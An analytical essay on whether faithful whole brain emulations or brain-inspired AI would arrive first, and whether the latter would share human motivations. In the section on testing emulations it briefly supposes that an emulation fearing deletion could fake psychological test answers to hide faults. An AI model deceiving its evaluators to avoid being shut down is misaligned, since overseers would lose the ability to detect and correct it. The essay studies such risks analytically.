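The memo gives a schedule for the period after AGI arrives:

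| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules for neurons | 3–12 months |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages have to happen mostly in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The author thinks about six months is possible if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. Failures could easily add more time, and the memo's summary suggests several years is more likely than several months. Schons adds that much of the work depends on skills learned over years at the bench, and on expensive equipment and human tissue that AI cannot supply by thinking.

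At the upper end of this schedule's time estimates, finding the rules takes the longest. The human scan happens last, but scanning is not the last technology to be finished, because the team would already have a working scanner and would be waiting to learn what to scan for.

AI can still reverse the order, because it speeds up analysis more than physical work. Suppose modeling needs 24 years of analysis and 6 years of waiting for cells and animals, while scanning needs 10 years of analysis and 10 years of physical work. Starting in 2026, scanning would finish in 2046 and modeling in 2056. If AI did the analysis ten times faster from the start, modeling would finish in 2034 and scanning in 2037. But if modeling needed 20 years of analysis and 10 of waiting, and scanning needed 14 years of analysis and 6 of physical work, modeling would still finish last with the same speedup. So a forecaster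 who expects AGI first should ask how much of each technology's remaining work is physical, which matters more than how hard the technology has been for human researchers.

Faster research would shorten the gap in calendar time, but it would help neuromorphic AI more than emulation. Once the necessary brain data exist, building neuromorphic AI is mostly software work, which AI can speed up a great deal. An emulation team still has to scan a human brain and test the result.

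## What to expect if scanning or computing finishes last

In the optimistic version of the safety argument, scanning or computing finishes last and the first brain-derived mind is a copy of a person. But while one team waits for a better scanner or a bigger computer, others could use the same neural models to build something other than a copy of a person.

### If computing finishes last

Suppose neuroscientists have finished their models and technicians have scanned a volunteer's brain, but no computer can run the resulting emulation. The team can still emulate smaller brains in the meantime, which would provide the early warning that Bostrom expected. Sandberg and Bostrom list milestones that run from an invertebrate to a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a human. If technicians train an insect or a snail before scanning it, they can check whether the emulation still responds as trained.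 Emulating large mammals would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and would let researchers investigate safety problems.

Going from a mouse emulation to a human one could take a long time, because a human brain needs at least a thousand times as much computing. Chip speed has been tripling every two years, and at that rate a team with a fixed number of chips would wait about 13 years. If memory bandwidth is the limit, the wait is about 29 years. Sandberg and Bostrom note that extra funding easily scales up computing facilities but does much less to close gaps in neuroscience, so the pace would depend on economic and political decisions. A government that saw a mouse emulation work and bought a hundred times as many chips could, at best, cut the wait from 13 years to 4, or from 29 to 10.

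The first human emulations would probably run more slowly than living brains, which would limit their contact with the physical world. At a hundredth of normal speed, an emulation could not control a robot, and anyone talking to it would have to stretch a five-second sentence over eight minutes. The emulation would have to live in simulated surroundings that ran just as slowly. Cheaper and faster emulations would come later. If one cost $40,000 an hour to run at full speed and the price halved every two years, it would take 20 years to fall to the wage of a worker paid $40 an hour.

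A slow emulation can do little harm before someone notices, but its operators also learn about it slowly. A personality change that takes a year to develop at normal speed would take ten years at a tenth of that speed. By then the operators might have moved to faster machines and made many more copies.

### Whether neuromorphic AI would run first on the same machines

Hanson wanted computing to finish last because emulations would then arrive gradually, but a gradual arrival would not prevent neuromorphic AI from coming first. AI builders would already have finished neural models and a complete wiring map of a human brain, and they would probably need less computing power, the one scarce resource, than emulation would. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Betts collected in *brain emulation*, Bostrom remarks that emulation is less computationally efficient than AI can be. A 2015 forum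 thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, describes one way AI builders could save computing power, which is to apply new findings about the brain to idealized neurons that barely resemble living cells.

Nobody knows how much less computing neuromorphic AI would need than an emulation, but there is reason to expect a large difference if computing finishes last. That order is likely only if an emulation has to model the chemistry inside synapses to behave like the original brain. Modeling that chemistry takes about a hundred times as many operations as the simplest spiking model. Neuromorphic AI might do without it, as today's AI does. If it needed only a hundredth of the computing, neuromorphic AI would be 8 to 20 years ahead of emulation, depending on whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth is the limit.

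A team with too little computing for a whole brain could still learn which details matter for intelligence by running one region at a time, stripping out details, and seeing what still worked. Until then, a defender of the hopeful half might be right that a complete map and complete rules need not reveal what to leave out. *Superintelligence 18*, another installment of the reading group on Bostrom's book, asks whether the first working emulation will copy low-level functions with little understanding or make heavy use of advanced cognitive neuroscience. A shortage of computing favors the second approach, which would produce the understanding that builders of neuromorphic AI want.

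### If scanning finishes last

Suppose neural models and computers are ready but nobody has a complete scan of a human brain. How much warning people get depends on what limits the scanners. If they are too slow, Sandberg and Bostrom expect the date to depend mostly on money, as it does with computing. Teams would presumably scan a mouse first and then work up through larger animals. If scanners cannot capture some necessary detail, a breakthrough could be sudden. Computers and software would already be good enough to go quickly from simple brains to complex ones, and a fairly small project could make that move.

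Microscopes can already resolve the wiring, so slow scanning looks like the more likely problem. Money alone will not let researchers cut a human brain without losing fibers, but their progress would at least be visible as they practiced on larger animals. A sudden breakthrough is more likely if the models turn out to need a molecule that nobody can stain yet. Both mouse and human emulations would then fail until someone found a stain for it.

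Computing may be cheap by the time a human scan succeeds, so many copies of the first person scanned could be running soon afterward. O'Callahan (2013), in *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity*, suggested copying particularly virtuous people. That may be hard to arrange because scanning destroys the brain, so the first candidates will probably be people who are dying or whose brains are already in storage.

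#### Cell models without a human wiring diagram

The hopeful half also requires that finished neural models be of little use to AI builders who lack a human scan. This seems likely, because a model of a neuron predicts how the cell responds to its inputs, but the wiring determines what those inputs are. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their fly model, it almost never produced the feeding response. AI builders could use training to find a wiring instead, but they already do this with much simpler artificial neurons, and it is unclear what realistic ones would add.

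Learning rules are the most likely exception. If brains can learn from little experience because of how their synapses change, the rules governing those changes might be worth copying into a network with any wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation research could help AI if researchers managed to efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules as a general learning system.

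AI builders would also have more wiring data than this defense assumes. Modelers need animal connectomes to test their rules, so by the time the models are finished, complete connectomes of flies and fish should exist, and probably one of a mouse. Researchers have already mapped a cubic millimeter of human cortex. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that nobody can reach whole brain emulation without first producing partial emulations, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. The disagreement is about which wiring matters. AI builders will have the useful ideas early if those ideas are in small local circuits, but they may need the final scan if the ideas lie in how the regions of a human brain work together. The local structure of the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which is some evidence that the useful ideas are in local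 circuits.

### Growing a mind without copying anyone

A team with finished models might not wait for a human scan. It could "start with a baby AI", as the reader who commented on *Bad Emulation Advance* suggested, and try to grow the brain from genetic instructions. A human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while a running model of an adult's synapses takes over a petabyte, more than a million times as much. The difference comes from growth and experience. The team would therefore need rules for how cells divide, migrate and connect, which a model of adult neurons doesn't include. It would also have to raise the simulated child. Twenty years of childhood would take four years at five times normal speed, but 2,000 years at a hundredth of normal speed, so this route requires plentiful computing.

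O'Callahan judged raising a mind from infancy to be riskier than copying an adult but less risky than designing a mind from scratch. A mind raised from infancy would probably be more human than a designed one, but its character would be hard to predict, partly because it would grow up in conditions nobody would choose for a child. He also thought copying an adult might be much harder technically. If he is right, teams would have a reason to raise a mind from infancy despite the greater risk.

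Partial human scans could be enough to build a generic human brain model without a theory of how brains develop. Technicians could scan a cubic millimeter of tissue in each of a thousand places, which together make up less than a thousandth of a human brain. Modelers could learn each region's typical wiring from these samples, add a coarse map of the long fibers between regions, and generate a brain with average wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom list a similar simulation among their milestones, a whole organism simulated from data about its species, but they do not count it as a true emulation because it copies no individual.

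A brain with average wiring would have no memories, so it would also need a childhood or some other training. Its motives would be a bigger concern. Sampling should work best in the cortex, where similar circuits repeat, and worst in small specialized structures deeper in the brain, which drive much of what people want. In Mark O'Connell's book *To Be a Machine*, Sandberg complains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view of emulation leaves out the "subcortical mess of motivations". A team that approximated these structures could end up with a mind that reasons like a person but has different motives. The team could reduce this risk by scanning the structures completely. The hypothalamus, for example, helps control hunger, sex and aggression but takes up only about 4 cubic centimeters, or a third of a percent of the brain.

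Animal scans are less promising as a route to a humanlike mind. A faithful mouse emulation would have a mouse's motives and abilities. Enlarging its cortex to human size would require knowing how mice and humans differ, and the result would be neuromorphic AI rather than an emulation, because no such brain has ever existed.

Partial human scans seem the most likely of these routes to overtake a complete scan, because they need less than a thousandth of the imaging.

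### What "intact" has to mean

Even if a copy of a person comes first, the argument holds only if the copy keeps that person's motives. A copy could preserve some of a person's properties and not others. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses a strict standard, requiring the program to behave "truly as a human" even over long periods. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes giving the emulation a large set of standard psychological tests and comparing its scores with the original person's. The aim is to match the person's scores, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

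Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or how closely the emulation's scores must match the original person's. Linssen and Koene say that even a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient. They expect the experience of being uploaded to change people's goals and personality, so they suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload. The original person has to take the same tests before the scan, so this comparison can't be done for anyone whose brain is already in storage.

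For safety, motives and self-control matter more than most abilities. An emulation that lost ten years of memories might still be as kind and cautious as its original, but one with perfect recall and damaged impulse control would not be. Most standard tests measure abilities, though some measure social understanding and helpfulness. People can also fake their answers, and although psychologists design tests to catch this, an emulation that feared deletion would have an unusually strong reason to hide its symptoms.

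### Crude and distorted emulations

In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom accepted that a faithful enough process could preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought a cruder technology would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He also thought emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even that kind of mind.

He did not distinguish cases by which technology finishes last, but his prediction is plausible in both hopeful cases, where the last is scanning or computing. A team short of computing power can run a human brain sooner by simplifying its neurons, and a team held up by scanning can accept a scan with lost sections. An emulation gets worse gradually as its builders remove detail, so an impatient sponsor has no obvious point at which to stop cutting corners.

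The extent of the resulting distortion is uncertain. In *Singularity Rising*, another book that Betts excerpts, James Miller argues that brains are robust, since people can usually still think after a blow to the head, an infection or a change in temperature. But he admits that moving a brain into a computer might cause changes that evolution never prepared it for. O'Callahan makes a similar point about losing a body, noting that people with severe disabilities cope without going mad. But these people keep some senses and some contact with the world. Sandberg and Bostrom report that sensory or motor deprivation seems to cause intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days, so an emulation would need a reasonably good simulated body.

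The table combines specific faults described by Linssen and Koene with others from Sandberg and Bostrom. The entry on protein production is an inference from research on how the brain stores memories.

| Fault | How it could arise | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synapses | Tracing software overlooks connections | Lost or distorted memories from before the scan |
| Missing neuromodulators | Scanners or modelers leave out a chemical signal | Abnormal mood, learning or perception |
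| Wrong rate of dopamine breakdown | Modelers misjudge how active an enzyme is | Weaker working memory |
| No protein production | Modelers drop it to save computing | New memories that soon fade |
| Time steps too long | Operators update the neurons less often to save computing | Neurons firing together when they should not |
| No spinal cord | Technicians scan only the brain | Near-paralysis for months of the emulation's time |
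| Crude body or surroundings | Operators economize on them | Intellectual and perceptual problems within days |

Some of these faults are easy to prevent. Adding the spinal cord, for example, would barely increase the work, because it weighs 2.5% as much as the brain and has only about 13.5 million neurons. Other faults may be hard to recognize. Linssen and Koene warn that low-cost emulations could make people prone to mental disorders, including some that do not occur in nature. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have a life not worth living, or be unable to express its wishes. Operators might mistake suffering for a technical fault, or miss it.

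Faults in the simulation are easier to find than faults in the scan. Operators can rerun the simulation from the same scan with shorter time steps or more precise numbers and see whether the behavior changes. Halving the time step roughly doubles the computing required, so this check is hardest to run when computing finishes last. When scanning finishes last, operators have enough computing for such checks, but they cannot recover a synapse the scanner missed.

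Animal emulations would help whether scanning or computing finishes last. A team could measure how many synapses a scan can miss before an emulated mouse forgets a maze, and use the result to set a standard for human scans. But tests on emulated mice could not show how missing synapses affect language or moral judgment.

### When a copy would come first

The hopeful half of the argument holds if the following conditions are met:

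- AI builders gain little from finished neural models, animal connectomes and small human samples.
- If computing is last, neuromorphic AI needs nearly as much of it as an emulation does.
- If scanning is last, nobody builds a generic mind from partial scans or raises one from infancy first.
- Sponsors wait for a faithful emulation, and have tests that can detect one with damaged motives.
- Operators leave the emulation's mind alone once it works.

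The second condition looks especially hard to meet, so the argument is weaker for computing than for scanning. The last condition depends on incentives. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out that engineers could make any simulated neuron fire and change the number of receptors on its surface, including those that affect what feels pleasant. Employers would want workers who concentrate on the task and cost less to run, and altering emulations might give them both. After enough changes, an emulation would be neuromorphic AI. Abundant computing would make such experiments cheap, so even if finishing scanning last produced an intact emulation, people might soon alter it.

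## What to expect if neural modeling finishes last

If neural modeling finishes last, builders will have a complete scan of a human brain and a data center that can run the result, but their rules for how cells and synapses behave will be incomplete. They will have to keep altering the model to get anything out of it, whereas altering a working emulation is optional. The pessimistic half of the safety argument predicts that attempts to complete the rules will produce AI before they produce an emulated person.

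### How repairs could turn into AI

The first run would probably fail in an obvious way. The neurons might all stay silent, or might excite each other until the whole brain fired as if in a seizure. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, one badly chosen number could have caused either failure, and a human model could have trillions of such numbers.

The team could correct the model by going back to the laboratory to measure what it got wrong, or by letting a training program adjust the unknown numbers until the model behaved as a brain should. Laboratory work is slow because each batch of neurons needs time to mature. Training mostly takes computing power, and this team has plenty of it. So when neural modeling finishes last, teams have a practical reason to train their models instead of measuring brains.

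*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes what could happen next. It uses "partial brain emulation" to mean anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. A team that fills gaps in its neural model by training adds algorithms that no brain uses. It can also find a training signal for usefulness more easily than one for being like a person. The result might match a human for 30 seconds and then diverge as its substitute learning rules took effect. AI developers could then copy the method, keep the brain-derived parts that helped, and stop trying to recover the rest.

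Fly research supports the middle step of this scenario, in which training finds a mechanism that does the job but isn't the one the brain uses. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same wiring. Some networks in which a motion-detecting neuron worked backward performed almost as well as those in which it worked correctly. There is no such evidence for the last step, in which these mechanisms would advance AI. The fly networks did not become useful AI systems, and the modelers trained them with methods that AI developers already had.

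A repaired human model would have to offer developers something new. The post's author thinks an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. A commenter on the post adds that language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so the dangerous part of a brain is whatever lets it work out something new. If so, as synthetic AI improves, a partial emulation has to do more before anyone wants it, which would shorten the gap.

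The gap also depends on whether AI builders can use any pieces of the brain they get, or need particular ones. Suppose an emulation needs 20 separate rules, and researchers are equally likely to find each one at any time between 2030 and 2080, independently of the others. On average, they would find the last one in about 2078.

| What neuromorphic AI needs | Average date | Gap before emulation |
|---|---|---|
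| Any five of the 20 rules | 2042 | 36 years |
| One particular rule | 2055 | 23 years |
| Five particular rules | 2072 | 6 years |

The spillover argument is strongest in the first row, where builders can replace whatever is missing with their own algorithms. But if they need several specific rules, they must wait almost as long as the emulation team.

### Cell knowledge and circuit knowledge

The rules in that example could be cell knowledge, meaning how a neuron or synapse responds to its inputs, or circuit knowledge, meaning what a group of neurons computes and why the computation is useful.

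| | Cell knowledge | Circuit knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Ion channels, dendrites, release of neurotransmitters | Methods of learning, the arrangement of layers and regions |
| Main sources | Recordings from single cells, stains, images | Theory, psychology, recordings during tasks |
| Does emulation need it? | Yes, for every type of cell | Not in principle, but it helps to find errors |
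| Does neuromorphic AI need it? | Mostly not | Yes |

Emulation teams mainly produce cell knowledge, while AI builders mainly want circuit knowledge, so the spillover argument works only if cell knowledge leads to circuit knowledge.

Detailed data about a neural network often does not explain how the network works. About thirty neurons in the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion generate rhythms, and researchers have had their full wiring diagram for years. After decades of electrical recordings, cell biology and computer modeling, they still cannot fully explain how the rhythms arise. Similarly, a commenter on the post points out that developers can read every activation inside a current AI system, but this has not given them a theory of how it thinks.

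Learning rules describe how synapses strengthen or weaken. They are facts about cells, but across a whole brain they also determine how an animal acquires new abilities. An emulation needs them in enough detail to preserve a person's memory and habits, while an AI might need only a rough version.

The slow learning rules, which work over hours and days, are also likely to be among the last that researchers find. Until researchers find them, partial emulations cannot learn as people do, so AI builders have less to take from them. After that, emulation should follow quickly, because the scan and the computer will already be available. The gap would then be roughly the time between finding a rough version of the learning rules and finding an exact one. That could be many years if the rough version is good enough for AI, or months if it is not.

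Emulation teams may also look for circuit knowledge on purpose, because an engineer who knows that a circuit is supposed to produce a rhythm can see at once when the model of it is broken. Schons treats spillover as a benefit, valuing emulations partly as tools for discovering nature's computational solutions so that people can use them elsewhere. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck for emulation. She said that progress in hardware and brain imaging would also speed up brain-like AI, but left open whether emulations or brain-like AI would gain more.

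### Byrnes's case that AI needs much less

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that circuit knowledge is far easier to get than a full account of the cells. He begins with an experiment published in 1996 by the engineer Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution to configure a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, but it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Some of its transistors did not work as on-off switches, and it seemed to depend on stray electrical coupling.

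Byrnes expects brains to be full of similar tricks. A neuron has a main effect on other neurons, but it probably also has dozens of side effects, any of which could have evolved a function. To explain fully how a brain works, researchers might have to measure mechanical stress on cell membranes or track chemicals that seem unrelated to firing. He doubts that anyone will manage this in the foreseeable future, even for the simplest worm.

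But a circuit can do something simple even when its workings are complicated. The crustacean neurons produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes argues more generally that people can work out what a useful circuit does and why that helps, and then write ordinary software that does the same.

He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's large folded outer layer. He sees it as a fairly uniform machine that learns to predict what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards, so whatever a piece of it does should make sense as part of that task. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499, and so would have no simple explanation.

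This leads him to conclude that the main principles of human intelligence should be much easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool. Nobody has a list of everything the worm's nervous system evolved to do, so nobody can tell which of its quirks matter.

Byrnes says his estimate of a few decades to human-level AI of this kind rests on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries, but says they mean the harder task of working out every calculation and how the cells perform it. He also says he took the crustacean example from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, without checking its references.

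Byrnes's general rule is open to question. Translating between languages is useful, but nobody has hand-written a short program that does it well. The systems that do it depend on billions of numbers learned in training. Byrnes could answer that the training method fits in a short program, and that this is the part worth copying. His argument is therefore convincing for methods of learning, which are mostly what AI developers want, and weaker for skills that a brain has already learned or was born with.

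If Byrnes is right, neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation, which strengthens that part of the spillover argument. But the claim that emulation research would help produce such AI gets weaker, because its builders could rely on theory, psychology and existing neuroscience, and would have little use for an emulation team's cell models. The gap between neuromorphic AI and emulation would then exist whether or not anyone worked on emulation.

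The commenter who worries about the brain's ability to work out new things is similarly doubtful about scanning, and argues that a map of the whole brain is unlikely to reveal anything about a small piece of cortex that an ordinary laboratory could not have found earlier. The cortex repeats similar circuits, thousands of small studies have already measured them, and atlases list the genes that each type of cell in the mouse cortex uses. On this view, AI builders need a theory more than additional data.

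The post replies with a more general argument. If a complete emulation can do something that existing AI cannot, some piece of the research, whichever it was, must have put that ability into a computer, probably before the emulation was complete. This is persuasive if the ability comes from a part that works by itself, such as a learning rule, but less so if the ability appears only when most of the brain is in place.

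### The continuum between copying and understanding

Byrnes treats the two projects as separate, but Christiano, in a 2014 comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, describes them as the two ends of a continuum. Simplifying a copy of a brain requires some understanding of it, and each simplification makes the copy less faithful.

Christiano also noted that before people build a machine that does something, they usually build one that almost does it and understand why it almost works, which helps with forecasting. He thought intelligence might be an exception, because people could watch a mind think and still not know how close it was to human level. A team repairing a faulty emulation could similarly have a capable AI for some time but see only a failed copy of a person.

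Grace agreed that there is a continuum but expected a jump along much of it, wherever ability still comes mostly from copying well. She had compared the situation to a locked box of advanced technology, and she revised this to many boxes. People would get the technology through a combination of skill at picking locks and understanding of what was inside, and more of one could make up for less of the other. The spillover argument assumes that this combination is mostly understanding.

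### What AI has taken from neuroscience

So far, AI seems to have gained more from knowledge of brain circuits than from finer biological detail. Convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition, go back to recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to it anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modeled on these two types of cell. Engineers kept the idea of applying the same detector across an image and combining its outputs in layers, but ignored ion channels, spikes and the actual wiring of the cortex.

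The benefits also took decades to arrive. Convolutional networks did not win the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012, when there was enough data and computing power to train large ones. A principle taken from the brain may therefore be of little use until other technology catches up. If neural modeling finishes last, computing power would already be plentiful, so this particular delay would probably be shorter.

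The history of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is different. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a version that learns from errors in its predictions:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, and V is the total future reward it predicts from a given situation. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, so the program raises its prediction for the situation it was in.

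Sutton and Barto drew on psychologists' experiments with animal learning, which required no knowledge of brain cells. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive, much as δ rises and falls. The formula already existed and helped neuroscientists explain this firing pattern. Neuroscience gained at least as much from AI in this case as AI did from neuroscience, though dopamine is often cited as something AI took from the brain.

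In The Conversation, Bostrom gave examples of what people already knew about the brain: it is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He thought a few more such principles might be enough for somebody to build a neuromorphic AI. None of his examples depends on a detailed model of a cell.

#### Detailed simulation

The Blue Brain Project is the best-known attempt to model the brain from the cells up. Led by Henry Markram, it used an IBM supercomputer to simulate columns of rat cortex in detail. *Big Neuroscience* (Larson 2015) reports that researchers widely thought the project showed little or nothing about how the brain causes behavior. It still inspired the Human Brain Project, for which the European Union approved over a billion euros across ten years.

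Larson's account of the Human Brain Project's methods resembles the repair cycle at a small scale:

1. Researchers took numbers for ion channels from published papers.
2. They converted printed graphs back into equations when the papers did not give any.
3. They ran a standard model of how those channels make a neuron fire.
4. The first simulation was usually wrong, so they adjusted the numbers until it matched the experiments.

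Larson worried that errors in models of single neurons would carry over into simulated circuits. Years of adjusting such models produced no widely used learning method, which counts against the idea that they are easy to turn into AI.

It is not a severe test, though, because the researchers were fitting neurons to laboratory data, not trying to make a circuit perform tasks. They also had to infer much of the wiring. A team with a complete human scan would have the real wiring, and could connect the model to a simulated body and train it. The post also attributes the thin record to neuroscience not yet having come far enough to provide much worth taking. That may be true, but someone could say the same after any number of failures, so newer evidence matters more.

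### What recent brain maps have done for AI

The MICrONS project was meant to help AI from the start. Its name stands for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, as the Allen Institute's *Learning the language of the brain* explains. More than 150 researchers completed the project's map of mouse cortex in 2025. The map is valuable to neuroscientists, but there is little public evidence that it or any other connectome has led to a better AI system.

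Investors think such a system is possible. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models, and the investment values the company at $2.5 billion. One of its neuroscientists has said that the company wants data at several scales to help find the brain's "core algorithm". *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites this quotation as evidence that AI developers would seize on better brain data. It is good evidence that they would try, but it doesn't show that they would succeed, and a model that uses less power isn't necessarily more intelligent.

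Developers have also started to experiment with the public connectome of the male fly. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes demonstrations in which they connected it to Doom and Minecraft and used it to trade Bitcoin. People can attach a fly's wiring to almost anything, but these demonstrations don't show that the wiring helps, because somebody has to link the simulated neurons to the game, and that link may account for most of the performance. An ordinary network of the same size might play just as well.

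As of 2026, people have the motive and the data for spillover, but no clear result. This fits both Byrnes's view that AI builders mainly lack theory and the view that the useful part is the learning rules, which no connectome contains.

### How emulation could arrive without neuromorphic AI first

Hanson and Bostrom both thought an emulation might appear suddenly if neural modeling finished last. The fly model shows how this could happen, because correcting its one free number could have turned it from useless to mostly right. A human model that was one correction away from working could improve just as abruptly.

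But a model can start working suddenly even if knowledge grew gradually. Suppose a model has 20 faults, any one of which is enough to ruin its behavior. Researchers could fix one a year for 20 years, and the model would fail until the last fix. Meanwhile, AI builders could use the first 19 corrections as they were made. For emulation to come first, those corrections would also have to be useless outside a complete copy of a brain.

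Neural modeling is most likely to finish last if teams repair their models by measuring cells and avoid both training and theory. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* rejects this strategy, which it calls "copy only", as unworkable. People who argue that emulation is feasible usually propose some way to save effort, and each way involves understanding or training. Tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which someone else could then train.

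The computing needed to run copied pieces of a brain is a reason to doubt that AI builders would want them. The commenter who doubts that whole-brain maps would add much to AI capabilities says that even the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, a game from 1972, in real time by simulating the individual transistors in a chip. Copying hardware without understanding it wastes a huge amount of computing. The comparison fits emulations that model ion channels or chemistry best, since a point neuron is already a great simplification. At that level of detail, AI builders would have to understand a copied circuit before it could compete with the AI they already have, and they might not do so before the emulation team finished.

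Even a sudden human emulation would probably come with a little warning, because the corrections that make a human model work should also make a mouse model work, and a careful team would test them on a mouse first. Some people worry about the mouse stage, because a rival could take a working mouse cortex, enlarge it and train it. Others doubt that a mouse brain could become dangerous however long it ran. This dispute matters less if neural modeling finishes last, because the human scan and computer would already exist and a human emulation might follow the mouse within months. A rival would have much longer to work on the mouse cortex if scanning or computing were delaying the human version.

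It therefore seems possible but unlikely that emulation will arrive before neuromorphic AI. For that to happen, AI builders would have to learn nothing decisive from cell models or from the theory and psychology that have helped them most so far.

### What would distinguish the two outcomes

Researchers could look for signs of either outcome years before a human emulation is close.

| What to observe | Sign of AI first | Sign of a sudden emulation |
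|---|---|---|
| An AI system with wiring from a connectome | It learns better than ordinary networks with equal training | The wiring makes no difference |
| A simplified learning rule from real synapses | It lets an artificial network learn from fewer examples | It works only with the rest of the cell's chemistry |
| Animal models as researchers add detail | Behavior improves with each addition | Behavior stays poor until one correction fixes most of it |
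| How teams repair their models | Mostly by training | Mostly by new measurements |

The first two are the most informative because they measure what AI builders would gain. The wiring test needs a comparison with a shuffled network, in which each neuron keeps the same number of connections, to show whether the particular wiring matters. It also needs a comparison with the best ordinary network that the same computing budget can train. A fly's wiring could easily beat the shuffled version but lose to the ordinary network, in which case AI builders would have no reason to use it.

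The third test is useful but easy to misread. Abrupt progress in an animal model would show only that emulations can arrive suddenly, not whether AI builders had been learning from the failed versions. Failure to find a useful learning rule in flies would not answer that question either, since flies have no neocortex. Results from mouse cortex would be better evidence about the kind of learning that AI builders hope to copy.

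## How to judge whether brain-inspired AI would have human motivations

According to the spillover argument, neuromorphic AI will be dangerous if it comes first because it will lack human motivations. Whether it would lack them depends on where human motivations come from and which of those sources the AI's builders copy.

### Where human motivations come from

Human motivations have three main sources. Newborns get hungry, feel pain and look toward faces, so some drives must be innate. Learning then attaches those drives to particular things, as when a child who wants comfort comes to want one blanket. Over the years, a person's history also forms loyalties, habits and ambitions, which are stored in the strengths of synapses.

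Byrnes assigns these sources to two parts of the brain. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia, and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Its signals are useless at first and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, controls reactions an animal needs from birth and sends the learning subsystem signals about what is going well or badly. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, his central claim is that all human motivation, including kindness toward others, ultimately comes from evolved mechanisms in the steering subsystem.

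In Sutton and Barto's learning formula, the steering subsystem roughly supplies the reward, r, and the learning subsystem predicts future reward, V. The same learning method can therefore produce very different behavior depending on the reward. Suppose two machines predict equally well that one plan would earn $100 but injure somebody, while another would earn $60 and harm nobody. If the first machine's reward is one point per dollar, it picks the first plan. If the second machine's reward also subtracts 50 points for an injury, the plans score 50 and 60, so it picks the harmless one. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* compares brain-like AI to a known type of reinforcement learning, which implies that the AI's builders would have to choose r.

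Some rewards are much harder to specify than money. Mice run from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it is often a diving bird. Byrnes argues that genes cannot wire this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and its neurons for "expanding dark shape" could end up anywhere. Mice therefore have a second, innate visual system in the brainstem, connected directly to the circuit for running away. Compassion is harder to specify, because recognizing that a friend is ashamed requires learned concepts that innate detectors lack. The human brain somehow connects its innate drives to such concepts, and an engineer who wanted to build a compassionate machine would need to find out how or invent another way.

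### Evidence for the division, and disagreements about it

The best new evidence comes from catalogs of the brain's cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the whole mouse brain. They show that the hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more cell types than the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, which mostly repeat the same few types in enormous numbers. Most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Neuroscientists had long expected the greatest variety in the cortex, where one estimate was as high as 1,000 types.

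They express the difference as a power law, in which a region with N neurons has about kNᵃ cell types. The exponent a is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. If a were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many types, and if a were 1.2, it would have about 16 times as many. One would expect this if learning needs more copies of the same circuit, while each drive or reflex needs its own. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence without letting food into the airway.

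Stimulation experiments connect these regions to motivation more directly. In rodents, activating certain groups of steering cells can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity. But the human evidence comes from a few unusual cases, and an electrode can also excite fibers that pass through the area. These cases show that stimulating steering regions can trigger complicated feelings, but not that those regions contain everything the feelings require.

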